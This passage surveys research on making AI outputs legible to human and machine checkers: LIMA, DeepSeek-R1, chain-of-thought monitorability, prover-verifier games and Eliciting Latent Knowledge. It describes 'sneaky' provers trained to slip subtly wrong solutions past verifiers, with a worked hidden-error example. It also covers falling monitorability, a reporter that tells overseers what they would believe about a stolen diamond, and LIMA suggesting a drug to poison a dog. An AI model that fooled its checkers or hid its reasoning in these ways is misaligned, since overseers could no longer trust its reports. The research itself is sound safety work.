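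Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, has since argued for giving the teacher a model of the learner. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduce a concept under a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", and design puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. Kim and her colleagues argue that a teacher with no information about the learner has to rely on luck or say far too much.

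Such a tutor might have helped the grandmasters, who still missed more than half of the final puzzles. But their results also show that some teaching may be possible without one, at least for experts, and the tutor is still hypothetical. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be wrong for a model that might deceive its user. A player could partly protect himself by having somebody else set the final puzzles, because a tutor that picks both the lessons and the test can make him look like a better student than he is.

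## Language models that follow instructions after very little tuning

A chess tutor built on a language model would take requests in ordinary language, and such requests leave out most of what people want. Suppose a hospital is testing a new drug, and an independent board meets every few months to decide whether the trial is safe to continue. Someone on the trial's staff gives an AI system the records and types, "Summarise this trial for the safety board." Those seven words leave a lot unsaid:

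- The board wants to know about harm, even if most of the records are about whether the drug works.
- One death matters more than 200 headaches, and it belongs in the summary even if the trial's doctors think the drug didn't cause it.
- Six cases of liver damage mean little without the number of patients who took the drug and the number of cases in the comparison group.
- The members know what a confidence interval is, but they haven't followed the trial from day to day.
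- Patients' names should stay out.
- The summary shouldn't make the drug look safer than it is, though the staff member might not mind if it did.

A new colleague would get most of this right without further instructions.

### Turning a wish into a task

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it isn't obvious how to put a system without a human model to good use. A system with a human model can use its information about people's preferences to work out what they are asking for. If the system has no human model, someone else has to turn a vague wish into an exact task that doesn't depend on knowing about people. Humans could do this, but Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how to automate it without modelling humans. Written specifications, like the one for the sorting program, also tend to have gaps, which is one reason researchers have wanted machines to do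 more of the interpreting.

A doctor could define the exact task for the safety board as filling in a form, with fields for every death, the number of patients in each group, and a count of each serious reaction in each group. A program could fill in the form without any information about what a board is, but the doctor would have to design another form for patients' families. She would also have to foresee what might go wrong. If several patients crash their cars after taking the drug and the form has no field for accidents, the board won't hear about them.

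### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970, carried out commands in English although it contained almost no information about people. It controlled a simulated world of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a user could type a command such as "Pick up a big red block."

SHRDLU could handle some of what its users left unsaid. When a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it replied that it didn't understand which one. When a user asked how many things were on top of green cubes, it asked whether that meant directly on the surface or anywhere above. It could also explain its actions. If a user kept asking why it had moved a block, it gave one goal after another, ending with "Because you asked me to," much as a doctor could move up MYCIN's tree of goals by typing WHY. SHRDLU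 had what Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, called "a simple model of its own mentality", meaning that it could remember and discuss its plans and actions, but it had no comparable model of the user.

This worked because about 50 words were enough to describe everything in SHRDLU's world. The two meanings of "on top of" differ only in which blocks count, and the program could work out both. Users could ask only for arrangements of blocks, so once a command specified one, there was little else to work out. A word such as "serious" is much harder to define, because no fact about the liver settles how much damage a safety board would want to hear about. A programmer extending SHRDLU to medicine would have had to define every word like this, and many of the definitions would have depended on what people fear or expect.

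The program was also more fragile than it looked. In a 1991 interview, Winograd said that he had worked through the sample dialogue line by line. SHRDLU would probably have answered questions close to the ones in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it usable by other people. Winograd (1974) concentrated on open problems in a lecture on the program in Tokyo and sketched a new way of representing knowledge. Later projects of the same type, such as Cyc, tried to give a program far more information about the world.

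### A thousand examples

Language models get much of that information from text. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that a system trained on human text and video was significantly more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in an artificial virtual world.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text instead of answering it. If someone types "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may add "Give me a recipe for cake". Developers therefore tune the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses.

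Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested how few examples are enough to tune a model to follow instructions. They tuned Meta's LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. Of these, 400 were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of community websites, and 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow. Another 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 came from an existing set of language tasks. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They chose the material with readers in mind. For example, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, and they began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question.

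Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with the leading assistants of April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had learned from human feedback. LIMA also did better than another version of the same LLaMA model, tuned on 52,000 examples of another kind. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. For 20 prompts unlike anything in the 1,000 examples, 16 of LIMA's answers met the requirements.

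LIMA's tuning examples included no conversations, and it was poor at conversing. In six of ten live conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. When the researchers added 30 sample dialogues and tuned the base model again, failures dropped from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They considered 30 dialogues too few to have taught the model how to hold a conversation, so they inferred that it had learned most of that in pretraining. Their general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

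LIMA was less good at noticing an unspoken bad motive. It responded safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent. When one user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked for something to slip into its food that would look natural, LIMA recommended a drug.

### Tuning without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned models on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted. Ordinary instruction tuning increases p(response | instruction), the probability of the right response given an instruction. Their version increases only p(response), so it gives the model examples of good responses but no information about which instructions they answer.

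They also tuned models on one narrow task each, such as writing poems from titles or solving school mathematics problems. A language model judged each of these models against one tuned in the normal way on LIMA's data. In the table, 50 per cent means that the two were equally good.

| Tuning | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
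| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models must already have learned which responses go with which instructions. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by comparing the probabilities that base models assigned to an instruction's real response and to a response written for some other instruction. Llama-2 gave the real response the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time, slightly more often than it did after normal tuning. The base model fails as an assistant because it assigns a higher probability to some other continuation, such as a second request, than to either response.

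Models tuned on mathematics problems answered general questions sensibly but often ended with four hash signs and a whole number, as the training problems did. Chess was the exception among the narrow tasks, because models tuned on chess games answered almost everything with a chess game. This may be because few openings are common, which makes the first moves very predictable.

In a final experiment, Hewitt and colleagues left Llama-2 untuned and adjusted its output with three handwritten rules. If x is the text so far and w is a possible next token, the combined system chooses w with probability

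p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x).

The first rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens, for example by lowering those of "I" and "should", which the base model used when it wrongly refused to answer. The third discourages repetition. None of the rules contains information about what an instruction means, yet the system won 24.4 per cent of its comparisons, which is well short of a good assistant. Of the three sample answers the researchers show, they think only the one on how to play kickball is really good.

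These results also mean that a company that wants a domain-restricted system can't assume that tuning a general language model only on synthesis routes will produce one that lacks knowledge of people. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test a narrowly tuned model as thoroughly as a general chatbot. To keep knowledge of people out of a model, its developers would have to restrict what it learns in pretraining, as Hubinger's STEM AI proposal does.

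### How much of the ability comes from pretraining

If three rules can turn a base model into a passable assistant, its ability to interpret requests must come mostly from pretraining. Human writing is full of requests followed by what the person wanted, and probably includes many reports to safety boards. Modern pretraining data may also contain examples written for instruction tuning, which would make the results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally added such examples, and found similar results.

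A thousand examples is also more text than it sounds. LIMA's came to about 750,000 tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, and nearly half of that was wikiHow articles. A model could learn a fair amount about readers from that much text.

Other critics argue that the hypothesis conflates how an answer is presented with how good it is. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model tuned on LIMA's examples with models tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task. On school mathematics, the specialised model was much more accurate. But when GPT-4o judged the responses by LIMA's own method, it preferred those of the LIMA-style model, even though many were wrong. In the terms used for the chemist's planner, LIMA's examples improved legibility more than correctness, and preferences alone would not have revealed the difference.

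In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong because training after pretraining does far more than adjust style. He compares this training to the work a Formula 1 team does over a season to get more out of a new car. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. Lambert still thinks much of a model's potential comes from pretraining, so his objection doesn't help the case for doing without human text.

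Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure it by the length of a program. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ.

The program has to contain any examples, prompts or extra parameters it uses. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task was already in the model. Nobody can calculate the shortest length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported the best they found.

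A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring a base model with 32 billion parameters to 72 per cent on school mathematics problems. Without help, none of the base models tested scored above 30 per cent. Instruction following took more data, with a 7-billion-parameter model needing about three megabytes to reach its best score of 68.5 per cent. That is still tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. The same network scored at most 26.6 per cent when it started from random weights, without pretraining.

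The gap between 26.6 and 68.5 per cent is good evidence that pretraining matters, but the test covers only the parts of an instruction that software can check, such as a word limit. A model could keep its summary for the safety board under 200 words and still leave out the deaths. A network that has learned nothing can apparently meet some of the checkable requirements with a little training. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) also found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar requirements and did poorly on 58 new ones.

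Pretraining on human text gives a model both conventions of language and information about what readers care about, and none of these experiments separates the two. A model may need only a convention of language to follow a request for a recipe with a recipe, but it needs information about what readers care about to choose which adverse reactions to put first.

### Taking subjects out of the training text

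To study whether a system must model human understanding to explain its results, researchers could remove text about social life and psychology from a language model's training data, tune the model to follow instructions, and test its explanations on readers. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest experiment filtered medical text out of the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a small program to recognise medical passages, down to individual tokens, in a large collection of educational web pages. They then trained language models that learned nothing from the tokens it flagged, and tuned the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, for chat.

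The filtered models did about as well on general instructions as a model trained on everything. But on common medical questions, answers from the models with token-level filtering scored three to four times lower for relevance and coherence, and 10 to 20 times lower for correctness. One answer began with the false claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers, so the scores don't show how well people would have understood them.

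The filtered models could also learn to decline medical questions. After a little more tuning, the models trained with a blank marker in place of medical tokens refused such questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. A system can therefore lack knowledge of a subject and still respond appropriately to questions about it. A domain-restricted planner, for example, might admit that it can't judge what a safety board would want.

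Rathi and Radford's result shows that a model can lose its knowledge of a subject and still follow instructions. A domain-restricted language model would have to know its subject without knowing about people, which looks much harder to achieve. Medical text is fairly easy to recognise, yet removing it also slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, and people come up in writing about everything. Even small amounts of text left in the training data can matter. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

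A model trained to predict only chemistry papers would still learn something about readers. Chemists write these papers for other chemists, so they define some terms and not others, defend the steps a reviewer might doubt, and skip what everyone in the field knows. The model would learn these habits, and the chemist with the seven-step route would want them in an explanation. It would also learn what makes a route look convincing to her.

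Other recent models have pretraining text restricted by date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters pretrained only on text from before 1930. Its books, newspapers and court cases contain plenty about people, but it saw no modern web pages in which users ask for help. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, reports that the instruction-tuned version seemed to struggle with the complexity of even fill-in-the-blank questions. It did better than other open-weight models and GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical context. The researchers attribute its trouble with questions to the tuning, though its size and errors in the scanned text may have contributed. These results suggest that a model can know a great deal about people and still be bad at working out what a questioner wants.

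A direct test would need two models with the same training in chemistry, one of which had also learned from general writing about people. Researchers could tune both on the same chemical questions and answers, then show working chemists sound and faulty routes with each model's explanations. As in the transit example, they would count how many sound routes and how many faulty ones the chemists accepted from each model. If the chemists accepted fewer faulty routes from the model that knew less about people, and about as many sound ones, those who favor keeping models ignorant of people would have evidence they now lack.

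## Language models trained for correct answers, then for answers people can check

Pretraining gives a language model many examples of people writing for readers, but later training can still leave its writing hard to follow. This happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

### Rewards for correct answers

DeepSeek started with a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English. It then used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many questions and reinforces the kinds of attempts that earn a high reward. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the company skipped the usual tuning on examples of good answers because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones.

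A program calculated the reward from two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct final answer, which the program checked against a known solution or by running the model's code. The other was only for putting the reasoning between two markers and the answer between two others. Neither part depended on whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared each answer's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

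A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. Each correct answer then gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A clear correct answer and one that keeps switching between English and Chinese both get 1.7, so training encourages them equally. DeepSeek penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, but replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. The penalty therefore limited how fast the writing could change more than how far.

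The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and after about training step 8,000 it often included the word "wait" as the model rechecked its work. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. The summary for the user contained only the final answer.

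Garrabrant and Shah had discussed the possibility that a system without feedback on its reasoning would come to reason in ways people find alien. R1-Zero is a mild case, since it still reasoned in human words and another language model could translate what it wrote. Pretraining had taught it how people write, but its reward did not depend on whether a reader could follow its reasoning.

### Readable examples and a reward for language

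To make the output of R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, easier to read, DeepSeek first collected R1-Zero's correct and more readable solutions. People rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek tuned the base model on several thousand of these examples before starting reinforcement learning. It chose the first person because users found "I" more engaging, but acknowledged that the style could lead users to trust the model more than they should, which is also a problem with other fluent explanations.

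DeepSeek then added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words.

If a question is in English and 150 of the 1,000 words of reasoning are Chinese, the reward is 0.85. A page of English nonsense would get the full reward. The formula therefore contains very little information about readers, and most of what R1 learned about readable reasoning had to come from the examples.

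For general requests, DeepSeek also wanted the model to begin by working out who the user was and what they needed, including needs they hadn't stated. In this part of the training, the company deliberately taught it to model the user.

The table shows the percentage accuracy at each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

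| Stage | AIME | CNMO | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| Base model tuned on readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Base model tuned again on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| Final R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

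The model in the second row had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the drop from 77.9 to 59.0 on AIME may overstate the effect of readability. The model in the third row is a fairer comparison. It was worse than R1-Zero at mathematics and science but better at programming. The final R1 recovered on AIME but still scored nine points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and four lower on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek changed several things between stages, so readability may not have caused either gap.

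DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward, but kept its language consistent with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered programming scores slightly, so keeping to one language seems to reduce performance only a little, at least for a model of that size.

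### How often reasoning is unreadable

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that reasoning models often combine English with fragments of other languages, as R1-Zero did. Researchers disagree about how often the mixed text is too garbled to read.

A researcher who posts online as Jozdien tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often filled theirs with random words and nonsensical phrases, then gave coherent final answers. The Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, almost never produced unreadable text, so reinforcement learning seemed to be the cause.

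The findings about R1 did not hold up. Several companies run R1 for paying users, and some apparently run it badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist repeated the test using R1 as run by a different company. The average illegibility score dropped from 4.3 to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5, whereas the original paper had reported 29 per cent above 7. The model also gave fewer wrong answers, 29 per cent instead of 40, so the garbled text probably came from a damaged setup rather than a better way to reason. Jozdien found this convincing and added that the language model grader had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

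*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also found R1 easy to read. A language model gave legibility scores above 99 per cent to the reasoning of R1, two Gemini models and an open model from OpenAI. These results do not show that R1-Zero was easy to read, because DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to fix R1-Zero's problems.

The reasoning of OpenAI's closed models may be harder to read. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that people have observed unreadable reasoning in these models and that it is difficult to reproduce in open ones. In nostalgebraist's experience, the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 on hard science questions starts out odd but legible and soon becomes a jumble. This is one user's impression. The published scores also have a weakness, because language models assigned them, and a model that reads Chinese and English equally well may easily follow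 a passage that most people can't understand.

By late 2026, developers were also reporting problems with monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading companies disclose. OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased substantially in GPT-6 Astra, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still described the reasoning as legible. An overseer can understand everything a model writes and still miss bad behaviour if the model does the important work outside its written reasoning. Davies and Bearman want companies to publish five measures, including a legibility score based on how easily a person can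 follow the reasoning. None of the three companies reports all five.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

DeepSeek had to know what readable reasoning looks like before it could write examples of it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried to make solutions easier to check without such examples or human ratings during training. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), they trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller one, the verifier, could check. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the problems were grade-school mathematics with known answers.

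The prover's prompt assigns it either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. Without the sneaky role, the verifier might accept any solution that looked tidy.

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the researchers train a new verifier on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. If V is the verifier's score for a solution, training increases

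log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

which teaches the verifier to score the right solution higher. The researchers then train the prover against this verifier, starting again from the prover's original state. The solutions that the prover writes in both roles become training material for the next verifier, which therefore sees the tricks that fooled its predecessors.

The prover's reward depends on V′, a solution's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1 in either role. The table applies this rule to an invented batch of four solutions.

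| Solution | V | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Wrong but plausible | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correct but muddled | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Obviously wrong | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the muddled correct solution gets a lower reward than the plausible wrong one. The researchers chose this rule because putting being convincing ahead of being correct worked better in practice. They also tried a stricter rule that gave −2 to every solution unsuited to its role. Under that rule, the sneaky prover quickly learned to produce wrong solutions but took longer to make them convincing. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without finding any mistakes.

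The game's ideal outcome has two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues first assume that nothing limits which solutions the provers can write. They prove that, under this assumption, the two properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover responds as well as it can, and neither gains by changing. Real networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the researchers could only look for approximate versions of both properties.

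### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover for correctness alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions got longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. DeepSeek's readers had trouble with competition problems in two languages, whereas here the same kind of reward made solutions to grade-school arithmetic hard to follow.

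The researchers hired 75 judges to test whether people could still check the work. Each judge had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The researchers excluded four judges whose answers were no better than guessing and collected almost 16,000 judgments. The judges got no feedback on their answers. They saw roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so they could not do well by accepting everything.

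| Prover | Accuracy on the problems | Judges' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Lowest | Few |
| Trained for correctness alone | Highest | More as training continued |
| Helpful prover after the final round | In between | About as few as before training |

The judges could reliably tell which of the original prover's solutions were correct. As training for correctness continued, the judges made more mistakes and took longer, especially on problems the prover often got wrong, which are the ones a reader most needs to be able to check. With the helpful prover, the judges became faster and more accurate from one round to the next, and the prover's accuracy improved too.

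The sneaky prover also improved at its role. One of its early solutions, to a problem about leftover lemonade, speculated about the seller's motives and relatives. A later problem had two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon and costs $50 a gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons instead of three. Every other step follows correctly, and each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. Someone with 45 seconds to check the solution could easily miss the bad division.

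People made more mistakes on sneaky solutions from later rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have caused the extra mistakes, although practice should have made the judges more accurate.

### A weaker program in place of the reader

The verifier stands in for a reader, as a half-trained version of AlphaZero did in the chess study. In the game, it learned only which solutions led to the right answer, without human judgments or information about the 75 people who would later check the solutions. But the verifier was a language model pretrained on human text, so the experiment doesn't show that a system with no knowledge of people could have done the same.

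Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what helped the small verifier check solutions also helped people. A likely reason is that neither can reliably solve the problems alone, the verifier because it is too weak and a person because 45 seconds is too short. Both do better with a solution in small, explicit steps and struggle with one that skips steps or solves the problem three different ways.

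The experiments with different verifiers fit this explanation. Legibility training went well when the verifier was pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used for the prover. With a verifier ten times smaller than the bottom of that range, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. A strong verifier may not need clear steps, and a prover so similar to it can more easily predict its mistakes. The researchers note that poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures at both extremes.

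The prover's starting point probably mattered too. Before the game, the researchers had tuned it on mathematics that included proofs and derivations written by people, and a small penalty discouraged it from moving far from that style. The starting point and penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the prover trained only for correctness had both and still became unintelligible. But training with the verifier may have done more to preserve the prover's human style than to create it.

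A verifier program could favor solutions that don't suit human readers. It can check long solutions without tiring, so it might give a high score to a ten-page solution in tiny steps that people wouldn't finish. If it had been trained on both English and Chinese, it might accept a solution that switches between them. Its training also wouldn't teach it to penalize text that people misread, as long as the text leads to the right answer. For example, a verifier trained on whether routes work wouldn't learn to prevent the chemist from mistaking a confidence score of 0.9 for a predicted yield of 90 per cent.

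The method also needs questions with known answers. Grade-school mathematics has plenty, but Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where answers are expensive to collect. A planner's developers would have to run many reactions in the laboratory, some designed to fail, before a verifier could learn to tell good routes from convincing bad ones. The researchers hope that training on many subjects with known answers would carry over to subjects without them, but they tested only one subject.

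Known answers also protect the reader. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right, each round eventually produced a prover that was mostly wrong. Later verifiers were generally harder to fool, but in the pilot study the judges' accuracy did not improve significantly. Rewarding the prover only for being convincing creates the situation Kumar and Garrabrant worry about, in which a system aims at approval itself.

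Even the full game produces a single network that can play either the helpful or the sneaky prover, depending on the prompt. By the last round, a small program trained to tell their solutions apart did little better than chance. People who use the helpful prover, like the engineers in the transit example, may struggle to tell clarity from flattery, so they depend on its developers to keep it in the helpful role.

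Weaker models may also become the intended readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* examines whether smaller models can follow the reasoning of larger ones, partly because developers may come to rely on cheap models as monitors. Training against a small verifier suits that purpose directly, but solutions meant for people still have to be tested on people.

### The legibility tax

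The helpful prover never became as accurate as the prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, citing an earlier essay by their co-author Jan Leike:

legibility tax = accuracy when trained only to be correct − accuracy when trained to be correct and checkable.

Whether the tax is justified depends on what readers do with the answers. As an invented example, suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right but is hard to follow, so readers accept 80 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. A second model is easier to follow but gets 80 right, a tax of ten points, and readers accept 90 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Readers then accept 72 right answers from each model, but six wrong answers from the first and four from the second.

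| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be correct | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 92% |
| Trained to be correct and checkable | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 95% |

Readers who check the work get 72 right answers from either model, but fewer wrong ones from the model trained to give answers people can check. Readers who accept every answer are better off with the model trained only for correctness, which is right 90 per cent of the time instead of 80. That model is also better when a program can check the answers, as Lean's kernel checks proofs.

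The legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured may be larger than necessary. They could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. They also used the same text as both the prover's working and its explanation. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes separating the two, with one model to find the answer and another to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check.

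## Separate models that translate or report for another model

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* uses one model, the solver, to find the answers and another, the translator, to rewrite the solutions for whoever has to check them. In principle, only the translator would need information about readers.

### A translator for a fixed solver

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee of KAIST in South Korea adapt Kirchner and colleagues' game by fully training the solver before the game begins. The solver writes a solution to each problem. In its faithful role, the translator turns this into a new solution and tries to convince a small verifier. In its sneaky role, the translator also receives the correct answer and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different answer.

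The translator is faithful if, for every problem,

final answer of τ(s) = final answer of s,

even when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier accepts all its correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution that anyone could write.

This definition of "faithful" compares only the final answers. The translator is prompted to keep the solver's reasoning but isn't rewarded for keeping it, so it could substitute a different argument. Readers of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper had a similar problem because the argument in the paper differed from the one Lean had checked.

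In the experiment, the solver and translator both started as Llama-2-7b-chat, an older Meta model, and the verifier was about a fifth their size. They trained on 16,000 grade-school math problems. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 other problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
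| Single prover trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, but its prompt contained the answer and told it to end with that answer. The single prover's 22.3 per cent may also exaggerate the benefit of separation because, as Kim and Lee point out, this prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. In Kirchner and colleagues' original experiment, the drop was only from about 80 to 60 per cent.

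Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, but they print an example. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver must find the total. The solver calculates 126 for today and adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation lists 42 and 126, then gives 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. Kim and Lee praise the faithful version for getting straight to the point, but it leaves out the one step a reader would need to tell the two solutions apart.

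The solver was wrong on 43 per cent of the test problems, and a faithful translator has to present those answers too. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both roles then aim to get a wrong answer past the verifier. Their training reward reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and v′ measures how convincing one is compared with the other three. When the solver is wrong, the reward is −2 if v′ is zero or negative, and −v′ if it is positive. With four versions v′ can't exceed about 1.73, so a version that is more convincing than average always gets a higher reward than one that isn't. This would do no harm at the ideal equilibrium, where the verifier rejects every wrong answer, but a person with 45 seconds to check a solution would miss some.

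### The SmartVault

Kim and Lee could check their translator easily because the solver had written down its answer. Sometimes a fact the reader needs never appears in the solver's output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and machines.

A model called the predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and a program searches for actions that lead to videos people like. Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take a diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would show the diamond on its pedestal, and people would approve the plan.

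To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the picture somewhere in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They propose training a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter is an interface model, and the predictor needs no information about the people asking.

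People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training.

- A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- A human simulator takes only the actions and the video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

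| Situation | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves an undetectable picture | Yes | No | Yes |

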